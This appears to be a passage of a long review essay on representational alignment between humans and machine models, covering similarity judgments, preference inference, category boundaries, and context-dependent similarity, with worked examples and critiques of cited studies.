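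The same U-shape appeared when the models had to recognize familiar objects in paintings, toys and statues instead of photographs. With alignment measured by ordinary correlation, the five most aligned models were right 61.6% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 39.2%, and the five least aligned 51.3%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shape from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by saying which of two known objects it is closer to. Let ε be the share of such comparisons on which the student's own similarities give the opposite answer. The useful information in each statement, in bits, is:

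C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student needs at least 1/C times as many statements as a student who agrees with the teacher completely. That is 1.9 times as many if they disagree on 10% of comparisons and 8.4 times as many at 30%. At 50%, the statements contain no usable information. At 90%, the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows the statements are usually reversed can reverse them.

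This may not be why the least aligned models did well. The theory predicts that models learn worst at 50% agreement with people, but the statistical test used each model's distance from the average alignment of all 491. A model can be well below that average and still agree with people on most comparisons. Related models also tended to have similar results. All the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of how their developers trained them.

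A model can learn quickly from features that people don't use, and moving it partway toward human similarity judgments could make it worse at learning. Alignment explained only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example, and even less when the new categories were handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images used to measure alignment. But in the AligNet study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, retraining networks toward average human similarity judgments usually improved their learning from one example, so partial alignment doesn't always make learning worse.

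A later experiment had people learn from machines instead. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from programs whose similarity judgments matched theirs to varying degrees. The learners' accuracy generally rose with the closeness of this match, or alignment. They learned about as well from a program with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8 as from one with no errors and an alignment of 0.3. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of a grid, an arrangement that people did not seem to expect.

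Neither study tested values. The right answer to a dinner invitation depends on the user, unlike the correct label for a photograph of a dog. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also measured alignment with pooled judgments rather than any one person's.

### Shared similarities, individual preferences

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to learning one user's preferences. They wanted a robot arm to learn how each person would like it to move, such as whether to carry a mug low over the table or keep it away from a laptop. Ten people each saw 100 sets of three movements and picked the two most similar in each set. The researchers used all 1,000 answers to train a network that gives similar movements similar embeddings.

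Each person then answered 100 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers used 70 of each person's answers to fit a separate preference model on top of the shared embeddings, and tested it on the other 30. These models predicted preferences better than models built on a network with random weights. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than in simulations.

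Bobu and colleagues also trained the embeddings without one person's similarity answers, then learned that person's preferences as before. The results were almost as good. This supports learning similarities from many users and preferences from each user individually, as Canal and colleagues proposed with their shared metric.

But the experiment made that division easier than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers told everyone that two features mattered, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, so people had good reason to judge similarity in the same way. They also assigned the preferences, for instance by telling a participant that there was smoke in the kitchen and the robot should stay high above the table. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" people's representations. A better test would let people use their own preferences. It would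 also compare embeddings trained on a person's own similarity answers with embeddings trained on the same number of answers from someone who groups the movements differently.

### When a person doesn't see all the options

So far, the system has learned from scores or stated preferences, but it could also infer what someone wants from what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual methods assume that people choose nearly the best action for their goals in the actual situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can lead to the wrong conclusion about a person's values.

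In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she treats all the buildings as locked, she will go to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building will conclude she prefers fast food.

The solution is to infer the person's preferences, R, together with the simplified picture of the task that they used for planning, T̃. Given their observed path, ζ, the probability of each combination is:

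P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips in different neighborhoods. On two of them, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. When she thinks she can reach both places, she chooses her favorite 95% of the time. The observer starts with no idea which she prefers.

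| Assumption about Alice | Chance of these trips if she prefers the bakery | Chance if she prefers fast food | Probability that she prefers the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about the unlocked buildings | 0.002 | 0.045 | 5% |
| She has a 50% chance of knowing | 0.476 | 0.048 | 91% |

The first observer effectively counts two visits against one. The second can explain all three trips by supposing that Alice likes the bakery but doesn't know how to get into the courtyards.

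Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations using mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some blocks in the mazes had notches, squares that a person could walk through. When a simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't use notches, they reached it in only one of three mazes. The usual method inferred with confidence that they preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred the person's picture of the maze gave the correct answer, pink.

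They also derive an upper limit on how much worse an observer could perform by ignoring the person's picture of the task:

γ × R_max × D/(1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward, D measures the greatest mismatch between the real and imagined results of an action, and γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. Small misunderstandings could therefore matter a lot in tasks with long-term consequences, though this is a worst case rather than a typical error.

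To test whether people take into account what others don't notice, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the same paths and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the difficult case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, while 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal correctly in each of the other three cases. Across the four cases, people's average judgments of preference correlated at 0.970 with the method that inferred both the walker's knowledge and preference, and at 0.757 with the usual method.

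Four cases are too few for a precise correlation. The instructions also explained that some people might not notice the notches, and that everyone would go to their favorite goal if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can reason this way when someone explains the possibility, but not how often they think of it on their own.

Unlike the values in the study by Wynn and colleagues, the preferences in this study belong to individual people, though simulated ones. This study also shows that the observer shouldn't just copy the person's representation. An assistant that treated every building as locked would understand Alice's choices but couldn't tell her how to reach the bakery, so it needs an accurate map as well as a model of hers.

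### Inferring what someone overlooks

A later study, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), tried to use people's driving to infer what they overlook. It assumes that a driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. Including an object takes attention, so the driver usually includes it only if it improves the plan enough, but habits also matter. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice more than someone from southern California.

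The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits, then estimated each driver's habits from 125 drives. The estimates were accurate for ice and traffic cones but less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that most drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving gave little evidence of those habits.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether the usual method could explain a driver's tendency to overlook ice as a liking for it. They let the method add a reward for driving over ice and adjust how random the driving was, but it still could not reproduce the behavior. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. This suggests that when a method is wrong about what someone notices, changing its estimate of their preferences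 can't always correct the error.

The method also worked in a simulator with traffic recorded on real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. But Banerjee and colleagues gave it the drivers' true rewards and a short list of possible habits, and they have not yet tested it on human driving. An assistant would have to simultaneously infer a user's preferences and what the user had noticed, often from a single decision. A user who declines dinner with the boss may dislike such dinners or may have mistaken this one for a performance review, and the assistant may have to ask which.

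## Sorting into categories compared with judging similarity

Users often give instructions that refer to categories, such as "hold my calls during work events". An assistant can follow this instruction only if it can identify which events the user counts as work events. A model can predict a person's similarity judgments well and still sort events into categories differently from that person, even though people tend to put similar things in the same category.

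### Scoring the match between two sortings

The six situations from the section on model recovery can be sorted by work or by formality. A person who sorts by work puts the board meeting, team lunch and pizza night with the team in one group, and the coffee, picnic and colleague's wedding in the other. A model that sorts by formality swaps the pizza night and the wedding. The two sortings agree on four of the six events, which sounds fairly good.

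The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs instead. There are 15 pairs of events. The person puts six of them together, and so does the model, but only two pairs are together in both sortings. Random groups of the same sizes would share 6 × 6/15 = 2.4 pairs on average. The index is:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average number together in each − number expected by chance)

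The score here is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or −0.11. Identical sortings score 1 and random ones average 0, so this model does slightly worse than chance.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much an event's group in one sorting tells you about its group in the other. With two equal groups, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the person counts an event as work. Learning that the model put it in the formal group raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worth only 0.08 bits. The formula again corrects for chance:

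AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the shared information, E is the amount expected from random groups of the same sizes, and H is the average uncertainty in the two sortings. The correction matters because small groups share a lot of information by chance.

| Model's sorting | I | E | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal events; informal events | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Board meeting; team lunch and pizza night; the other three | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
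| Every event in its own group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Without the correction, a model that grouped nothing would get the same score as one that came close to the person's sorting.

### Where a category ends

Sorting events into a named category requires a decision that similarity judgments don't reveal, which is how far the category extends. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, describe a threshold model of this decision. In a simple form, the chance that a person counts an item as a member is:

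P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − t))

Here m is how strongly the item belongs to the category and t is the person's threshold. The wedding had a work score of 3. Someone with a threshold of 2 would count it as a work event 73% of the time, and someone with a threshold of 5 would do so 12% of the time. Yet these two people could agree exactly about how alike the six events are and give the same odd-one-out answers.

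People also differ in which items they think belong most in a category. Hampton and Passanisi describe a 2013 study in which Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms found that the threshold model fitted five of eight categories better when they divided people into groups that ordered the items differently. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, while another group did the reverse.

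Some categories follow rules that override similarity. In data from the 1970s, people rated bats as moderately typical of birds but very rarely counted them as birds. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives the example of receiving stolen goods, which is a crime only if the goods had already been stolen and the accused possessed them and knew they were stolen. An innocent buyer's case might look almost the same as a guilty buyer's. A user could have a similar rule, such as holding calls whenever a client is in the room, even when the occasion is relaxed.

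### Language models' clusters and human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

The researchers grouped each model's embeddings with k-means, which starts with one center per category and assigns every item to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its items and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The first version of the paper, posted in May 2025, used only static embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent a word before the model processes any context. The latest version, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds embeddings from every hidden layer,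 taken while the model reads a sentence such as "This is a robin."

The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. The older word-embedding methods Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as modern models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in English, but they outperformed smaller ones when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

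These numbers warrant some caution. A table in the paper's appendix gives BERT-large static AMI scores of 0.16 to 0.27 and puts most Llama scores near zero, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The table also has negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so it contains at least one error. The human categories are imperfect too, since they seem to include the bat as an atypical bird. If so, a model would lose points for putting the bat with mammals, where most people would put it.

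Shani and colleagues then tested typicality. For each item, such as "robin", they calculated the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of its category's name, "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The table shows the range of correlations across the three datasets.

| Model | Static embeddings | Layer with the best category match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.25 to 0.38 | −0.12 to 0.15 |
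| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| T5 Large | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.15 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.35 to 0.44 | No hidden layers |

The embeddings match people's typicality ratings less well than they match people's categories, and for three of the four models with hidden layers, the typicality match is weaker still in the layer that sorts the items best. A good match on sorting is therefore only weak evidence that the same embeddings reflect which members people find typical. But the test covers only embeddings, and a chatbot's answers might match people's typicality ratings better.

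### Are people's categories less efficient?

The paper's best-known finding concerns compression. A category is efficient, in this sense, if it groups many items together while keeping unlike items apart. Shani and colleagues measure the balance with this quantity, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. It is zero if everything is in one group and highest if every item has its own group. D is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its group, and β sets how much D counts toward L. The k-means groups had lower L than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people's categories are less compact but richer and more flexible.

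However, the comparison favors the models. People's categories come without embeddings, so D for those categories has to use the model's embeddings, and k-means forms its groups to make D small in those same embeddings. With the six events, for example, both sortings have two groups of three, so I(X; C) is 1 bit for each, and β is 1.

| Sorting | L with the model's formality scores | L with the person's work scores |
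|---|---|---|
| Person's groups (work or not) | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| Model's groups (formal or informal) | 2.8 | 10.9 |

Each sorting looks efficient when measured with the numbers that produced it, but inefficient when measured with the other sorting's numbers. Higher L for human categories is therefore evidence that people group things differently from the model, but not that they compress less. Across 13 models, L also had no clear relationship with performance on a standard knowledge benchmark (correlation of −0.20).

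By contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) find in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient, although some leading models end up with simpler category systems.

### Consistency across tasks in models

Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used several psychological tasks to estimate how people and models organize the same concepts. People's results were much the same across tasks. On any one task, each model's results were fairly close to people's, but they varied more from task to task, which a study using only one task would have missed.

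Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Later studies have found other mismatches within a single model. For example, Du and colleagues found mismatches between Qwen2-VL's answers and its embeddings, and Bollepally and colleagues found them between GPT-4's ratings and the similarities calculated from those ratings. These studies compared different measures and did not repeat the 2023 experiment, so they don't show whether the best current chatbots are as consistent across tasks as people are.

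The human result also concerns group averages. It doesn't follow that one person's departures from the average on one task will reappear on another.

### People who agree on one task but not another

Suppose one person thinks darts is a more typical sport than hiking, and another thinks the opposite. We might expect the first to consider skill an important feature of sports and the second to consider physical exercise more important. Most theories of concepts predict this link because they assume people judge items by their features.

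Hampton and Passanisi tested the prediction with students in Sicily. In their first study, students rated how typical 12 items were of each of six categories (insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables). They also rated how important 12 features were for deciding whether something belonged to a category. They did both tasks twice, two weeks apart.

People had lasting individual views about both typicality and the importance of features. Their typicality ratings correlated with their own earlier ratings at 0.62 on average, but with other people's at 0.37. For the importance of features, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.32.

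For each category, the researchers then made a table of how similar each pair of students were in their typicality ratings, and another for their importance ratings. Comparing these tables works like RSA, except that the rows and columns are people instead of items. The typicality tables from the two sessions correlated at 0.28 and the importance tables at 0.33, so students whose ratings were similar in one session tended to have similar ratings in the other. But the typicality tables correlated with the importance tables at only 0.07.

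Even that small figure may have nothing to do with particular concepts, because a careless student would differ from everyone else on both tasks and in every category. To control for this, Hampton and Passanisi compared typicality in one category with importance in another, such as fish and sports.

| Sample | People | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
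| Study 2A | 29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Study 2B | 28 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Study 3, with rankings | 23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The difference in Study 3 was not statistically significant, and a fifth sample, from the 1980s, showed no link either. The control was useful in Study 1, where the researchers had excluded five students whose answers were suspiciously alike. Including them would have raised the same-category figure to 0.15, but also the control to 0.17.

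The chosen features were relevant to typicality. Across a wider set of 24 items per category, an item's average typicality correlated at about 0.80 with the number of these features it had. Features therefore explain well which items people in general find typical, but in these samples they didn't explain why one person's view differed from another's.

### When a link appears

In a follow-up, 188 students did both tasks for sports and for fish, finishing one category before starting the other. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) reports the correlations between the two kinds of table.

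| Comparison | Usual instructions | Instructions that linked the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Fish | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Different categories | 0.16 | 0.12 |

With the usual instructions, there was a slight link. When Hampton shuffled the participants, the correlations varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, so each category's advantage over the control is only about one standard deviation. Telling students to base their second set of answers on the first seems to have removed the link for sports, although it should have strengthened it.

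Hampton suggests that people think in two different ways. They may judge whether snooker is a typical sport by comparing it with their general impression of sports, but judge whether exercise is an important feature of sport by trying to work out a rule, drawing on what they have heard about sport's purpose. Scientists can be inconsistent in the same way. Hampton cites a survey in which members of societies that study behavior often contradicted themselves about which features define "behavior" and which examples count.

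*Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization* (Djalal, Hampton and colleagues, 2018) found a clearer link by using a more direct analysis, and it used category sorting instead of typicality ratings. Sixteen people listed the properties of eight categories, such as fruit and vehicles, then clicked on the pictures that belonged to each one. Another group judged which properties each pictured object had.

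Comparing tables of how similar people were to each other again gave correlations near zero (0.03 and −0.07 for two ways of measuring similarity in properties). Djalal and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from that person's own list of properties. For example, if someone had described fruit as sweet and juicy, a picture scored higher the more judges had said that the object was sweet or juicy. A second score used properties that only other people had listed.

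An increase of one standard deviation in a picture's score multiplied the odds that a person would include it by about 2.4 when the score was based on the person's own properties, and by about 7.5 when it was based on other people's. To test whether people's lists were better at predicting their own choices than someone else's, Djalal and colleagues randomly reassigned everyone's choices 1,000 times. In nearly 99% of the shuffles that gave a usable result, the lists had less weight in predicting the reassigned choices than the original ones.

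In a second experiment, 75 people sorted 24 words for each of three categories. They said yes or no to between 34 and 39 suggested properties instead of listing properties from memory. The properties they accepted now predicted their choices well, and the ones they rejected didn't add significantly to the prediction. The accepted properties had less weight in every shuffle. People may use properties they recognize but wouldn't think to mention.

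Djalal and colleagues give several reasons why the two analyses disagree. Two people may accept the same properties but disagree about which items have them. The tables of similarity between people are also unreliable, and correcting Hampton and Passanisi's results for this raises the average correlation to about 0.35. But that figure is probably too high, because Hampton and Passanisi averaged each student's two sessions before comparing the tasks, which made their tables more reliable than the correction assumes. The correction also doesn't remove the similarities that appear between different categories.

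The shuffling results are good evidence that individuals' properties and categories are related. They don't show how many more of a person's choices we could predict correctly by using that person's own properties instead of someone else's, which is what matters for a user model.

### Testing a user model on the user's own categories

A person's answers on one task may poorly predict their answers on another, so a model that fits a user's similarity judgments needs a separate test on that user's categories. The user could sort some new events, and researchers could compare this sorting with the model's using the ARI. As with similarity judgments, the user should repeat the task later, and researchers should check that the model fits this user better than it fits others.

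A model could fail the sorting test for different reasons. If it ranks events from most to least work-related as the user does but puts the boundary in the wrong place, a few yes-or-no questions about borderline events may be enough to correct it. If the user instead follows a rule about clients, more odd-one-out questions are unlikely to reveal the rule, so the assistant should ask about it directly. The experiments by Djalal and colleagues suggest offering the user a list of possible reasons, as well as asking for reasons in the user's own words.

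The choice of events also affects the score. Hampton and Passanisi included a very typical item and a clear non-member in each category in Study 3, but excluded such items from their Study 1 analysis. Agreement between people on typicality was 0.37 in Study 1 and 0.52 in Study 3, and they attribute the increase to these easy items. The test should therefore include many events like the colleague's wedding, which users may classify differently.

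## Odd-one-out choices that change with context

A colleague's wedding is quite like a board meeting if you are deciding what to wear, but not much like one if you are deciding whether to take calls. A dissimilarity matrix has only one number for the pair, so a person's matrix may describe how they see the two events only for the question they had in mind when they compared them.

### Goodman's objection

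The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that how similar two things are isn't fixed until someone says in what respect to compare them (Goodman, 2020, French translation).

Goodman argued that we can't define similar things as those that share many properties, because every pair of things shares the same number. He treated each property as the class of things that have it. If the world contained only the dinner, the drinks and the team meeting, the dinner and the drinks would belong to two classes together, one containing just those two and one containing all three. The dinner and the meeting would also share two classes, as would the drinks and the meeting. In a world of n things, every pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) classes, which is 16 for six events.

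Most of these classes are of no interest, and we could count only the important ones, but which ones are important depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going and who owns them.

A statement about motion also needs a frame of reference, and it is complete once we give one. Goodman thought similarity had a further problem, because once we name the respect in which two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". If we say that the wedding and the board meeting are similar in being formal, we are only saying that both are formal.

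Similarity tests would be of little use if people chose at random which aspects of things to compare, so psychologists have tried to find out what makes people's judgments change.

### Tversky's experiments with countries

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described things as sets of features instead of points in a space. The similarity of a to b is:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

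The three terms measure the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. The function f gives more weight to features that stand out. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so Tversky expected α to be larger than β.

Giving the two countries' own features different weights makes similarity depend on direction. Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a value of 5, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own features 4, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. Israeli students' choices fitted this pattern, with 66 out of 69 preferring the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and their ratings were higher on average when the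 more prominent country came second. Cosine similarity and ordinary distance can't reproduce this asymmetry, because they are the same in both directions.

The odd-one-out task avoids the problem because it doesn't specify a direction of comparison, but its wording could still affect people's answers. When asked which of two pairs was more similar, 67% of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but 70% of another group chose the same pair when asked which was more different. Tversky attributed this to people giving more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. People might therefore answer differently when asked for the odd one out than when asked for the two most similar things, although the softmax rule treats these as the same choice.

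Tversky also tested whether similarity depends on the other things a person is considering. Two groups of 35 students chose which of three countries was most like Austria. The first two countries were the same for both groups, but the third was different.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

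Tversky thought that people group the countries first and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. When the set included Poland, 60% of another group of students paired Austria with Sweden, presumably because neither was communist. When it included Norway, 96% paired Austria with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, choices shifted by an average of nine percentage points in the direction Tversky predicted.

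At least part of the shift has a simpler explanation. People who think Austria is like a Scandinavian country can choose only Sweden in the first set, but can choose Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden and Norway together received 40% of the choices in the second set, not far below Sweden's 49% in the first.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiment with slightly updated countries. The average shift was 7.8 percentage points for 198 Dutch students and 4.4 for 201 American online workers. Participants also ranked all three options. Norway can take first choices away from Sweden without changing whether people rank Sweden above Hungary. In the rankings, the shifts were −1.2 and 1.2 points, neither significant. A similar experiment with drawings of faces found a 17.5-point shift in the rankings of one sample but not in the other,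 and the four results combined showed no reliable effect. Tversky's choice data are therefore weak evidence that a third option changes how similar the other things seem.

### How a comparison selects its own features

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people described or rated pairs. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is flexible but argue that comparing two things helps determine which respects matter.

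In the first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One, for example, could be seen as having three prongs and a wide base, or four prongs, one of them warped. Students tended to describe it as having the same number of prongs as the object they compared it with. On average, each ambiguous drawing received about 16 descriptions that fitted the drawing beside it and five that fitted the other interpretation. Students therefore decided on some of a drawing's features only while comparing it with another drawing.

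In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 when students rated that pair alone, but 4.0 when they compared black with both white and red. The score for black and red rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9. Medin and colleagues suggest that the difference in brightness dominates when black and white appear alone, while adding red draws attention to the fact that neither has a hue. Context can even reverse which pair is more similar. Students rated sunrise as more like sunbeam (5.2) than sunset (4.6) when they rated the pairs separately, but more like sunset (6.4) than sunbeam (5.7) when they rated them together.

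Substitution can't explain these results, because students rated every pair instead of choosing between options. But reversals occurred in only two of the eight sets with opposites. Medin and colleagues had also expected metaphorical pairs, such as skin and bark, to lose similarity relative to same-category pairs, such as skin and hair. The gap widened because the ratings of same-category pairs rose from 5.0 to 5.8, while those of metaphorical pairs hardly changed.

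Medin and colleagues reply to Goodman that similarity changes in regular ways, so people can often work out the relevant respects from the things compared. The word "similar" can also convey more than one property. If someone tells you that an event will be like a board meeting, you may expect an agenda, formal clothes and silenced phones, even though they mentioned none of these. Their reply is a good one when the context is visible, as when red is shown beside black and white, but a researcher can't use it to learn which purpose a participant has in mind. Medin and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the context was pets, which the pair alone would not suggest.

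### Keeping the space and changing the weights

Researchers can accept Tversky's results and still represent things as points. In 1986, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed that the points stay where they are while attention stretches some dimensions of the space and shrinks others. His distance formula is much like the one INDSCAL uses for personal weights, but his weights depend on the task as well as the person.

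In Nosofsky's model, people categorize an item by comparing it with cases they already know. Similarity falls exponentially with distance d, as e^(−d), and the probability that people put the item in a category is its total similarity to that category's known members divided by its total similarity to all known cases.

Suppose a person took calls at drinks with friends and held them during the team meeting. With equal weights for work and sociability, the dinner with the boss is 3.16 from the drinks and 4.47 from the meeting. Its similarities to them are 0.042 and 0.011, so the model predicts a 21% chance that the person will hold calls at the dinner. If the same person is thinking about work, the weight on work rises to 4, while the map and the person's knowledge of the three situations stay the same. The distances become 6.08 and 5.66, and the chance rises to 60%.

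In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky built a map of 16 items from the mistakes people made when identifying them. The same map accurately predicted how people sorted the items in four categorization tasks, as long as the attention weights could differ between tasks.

This answers part of Goodman's objection, since a single map can account for several sets of judgments. But an assistant has to know the weights before the user answers, so it needs a rule for working them out from the context.

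### Born and colleagues' context-sensitive model

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn such a rule for photographs. In one example, the three images are a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. With a deer as the context, the human answer is the canoe, because the other two images contain animals. The context-sensitive model also picks the canoe.

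The human answers come from Brett Roads and Bradley Love's large 2021 dataset of similarity judgments about ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the one in the center. Born and colleagues made six triplets from each trial by combining the two chosen images with each of the six remaining ones. They treated the central photograph as the context and the unchosen image in each triplet as the odd one out.

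The model works in three steps:

1. An existing image network gives each photograph an embedding of 768 numbers. The model multiplies the embedding by a table of weights, W, adds a constant to each number and rescales the result to a length of 1. This step is the same in every context.
2. A single-layer network turns the context photograph's embedding into a second table, A_c, which determines how much each number in the other embeddings counts.
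3. The model calculates the similarity of each pair and applies the softmax rule to get the probability of each odd one out.

If x_i and x_j are the rescaled embeddings of two images, their similarity in context c is:

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

If A_c is the identity matrix, which leaves every number unchanged, this is cosine similarity. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart has a similarity of 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding the deer as context doubles the weight of the animal number and halves that of the vehicle number, the cart's similarity to the canoe falls to 0.4 and its similarity to the dog rises to 1.2, so the canoe is the odd one out.

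The real A_c can also combine numbers, so it can strengthen directions that match no single number in the embedding. Born and colleagues note that human attention seems limited to certain fixed dimensions, which makes their model more flexible than people in this respect.

Training makes this loss as small as possible:

−mean of log P(the odd one out) + λ₁‖W − I‖² + λ₂ × mean of ‖A_c − I‖²

As in the loss for the personalized DreamSim models, the terms after the first are penalties. They add up the squared differences between each table and the identity matrix, which keeps the model close to the original embeddings and to cosine similarity.

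Born and colleagues used about a million trials for training and 125,710 for testing. They started from three image networks and versions of them that AligNet had adjusted to better match average human similarity judgments. The context-free model in the table has W but not A_c.

| Starting network | Unfitted | Context-free | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
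| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 15% over the context-free model. This figure matches the AligNet versions, whose accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. Further context-free fitting had added only 0.6 to 2.4 points to their accuracy. A good starting network still matters, since the original ViT with context was less accurate than every AligNet version without it.

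The task may exaggerate the importance of context. Participants compared each image with the central photograph rather than choosing an odd one out, and the context-free model never receives that photograph. A simple rule that picks the image least like the deer would also choose the canoe, but Born and colleagues don't report how well such a rule would do.

They acknowledge that the two images a participant chose need not resemble each other. Someone shown dinner with the boss might choose drinks with friends and the team meeting, each for a different reason. The triplet would then contain the drinks and the meeting as a pair, although their cosine is 0 in the first section's example.

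The context in this study is always an image. Born and colleagues leave recent experience, goals and motives to later work, but an assistant would need to account for them. For example, a user packing for a trip may group things by what will be useful there, and the assistant may have no image to infer this from.

### Separating the person from the context

Each trial in the ImageNet data has one answer from one participant, and the model learns one rule for everybody, so it can't show whether two people would respond to the same context in the same way. Tests of individuals usually record who gave each answer, but not the context that person had in mind. Tversky observed that people generally infer the relevant features from the context when nobody specifies them, and that different people may weight those features differently.

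Suppose two people both give work a weight of 4 when they think about calls and a weight of 1 when they think about which events they would enjoy. A researcher asks them which of the dinner, the drinks and the meeting is the odd one out, but doesn't say what the comparison is for. One person is thinking about calls and picks the drinks, while the other is thinking about enjoyment and picks the meeting. Their dissimilarity matrices differ, although they would agree if they had the same context in mind.

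A retest might not reveal why someone made a choice, as with S11, who arranged photographs by shape. If the first person takes the test at work both times, they may think about calls both times. Thinking about calls at work can be a lasting habit, but it won't help an assistant predict their choices when they have something else in mind.

A better test would give everyone the same contexts, such as "You are deciding which calls to hold" and "You are deciding what to wear", and repeat each one on another day. If two people's matrices correlate at 0.3 without a context and at 0.6 when both are thinking about calls, much of the apparent difference between them came from context.

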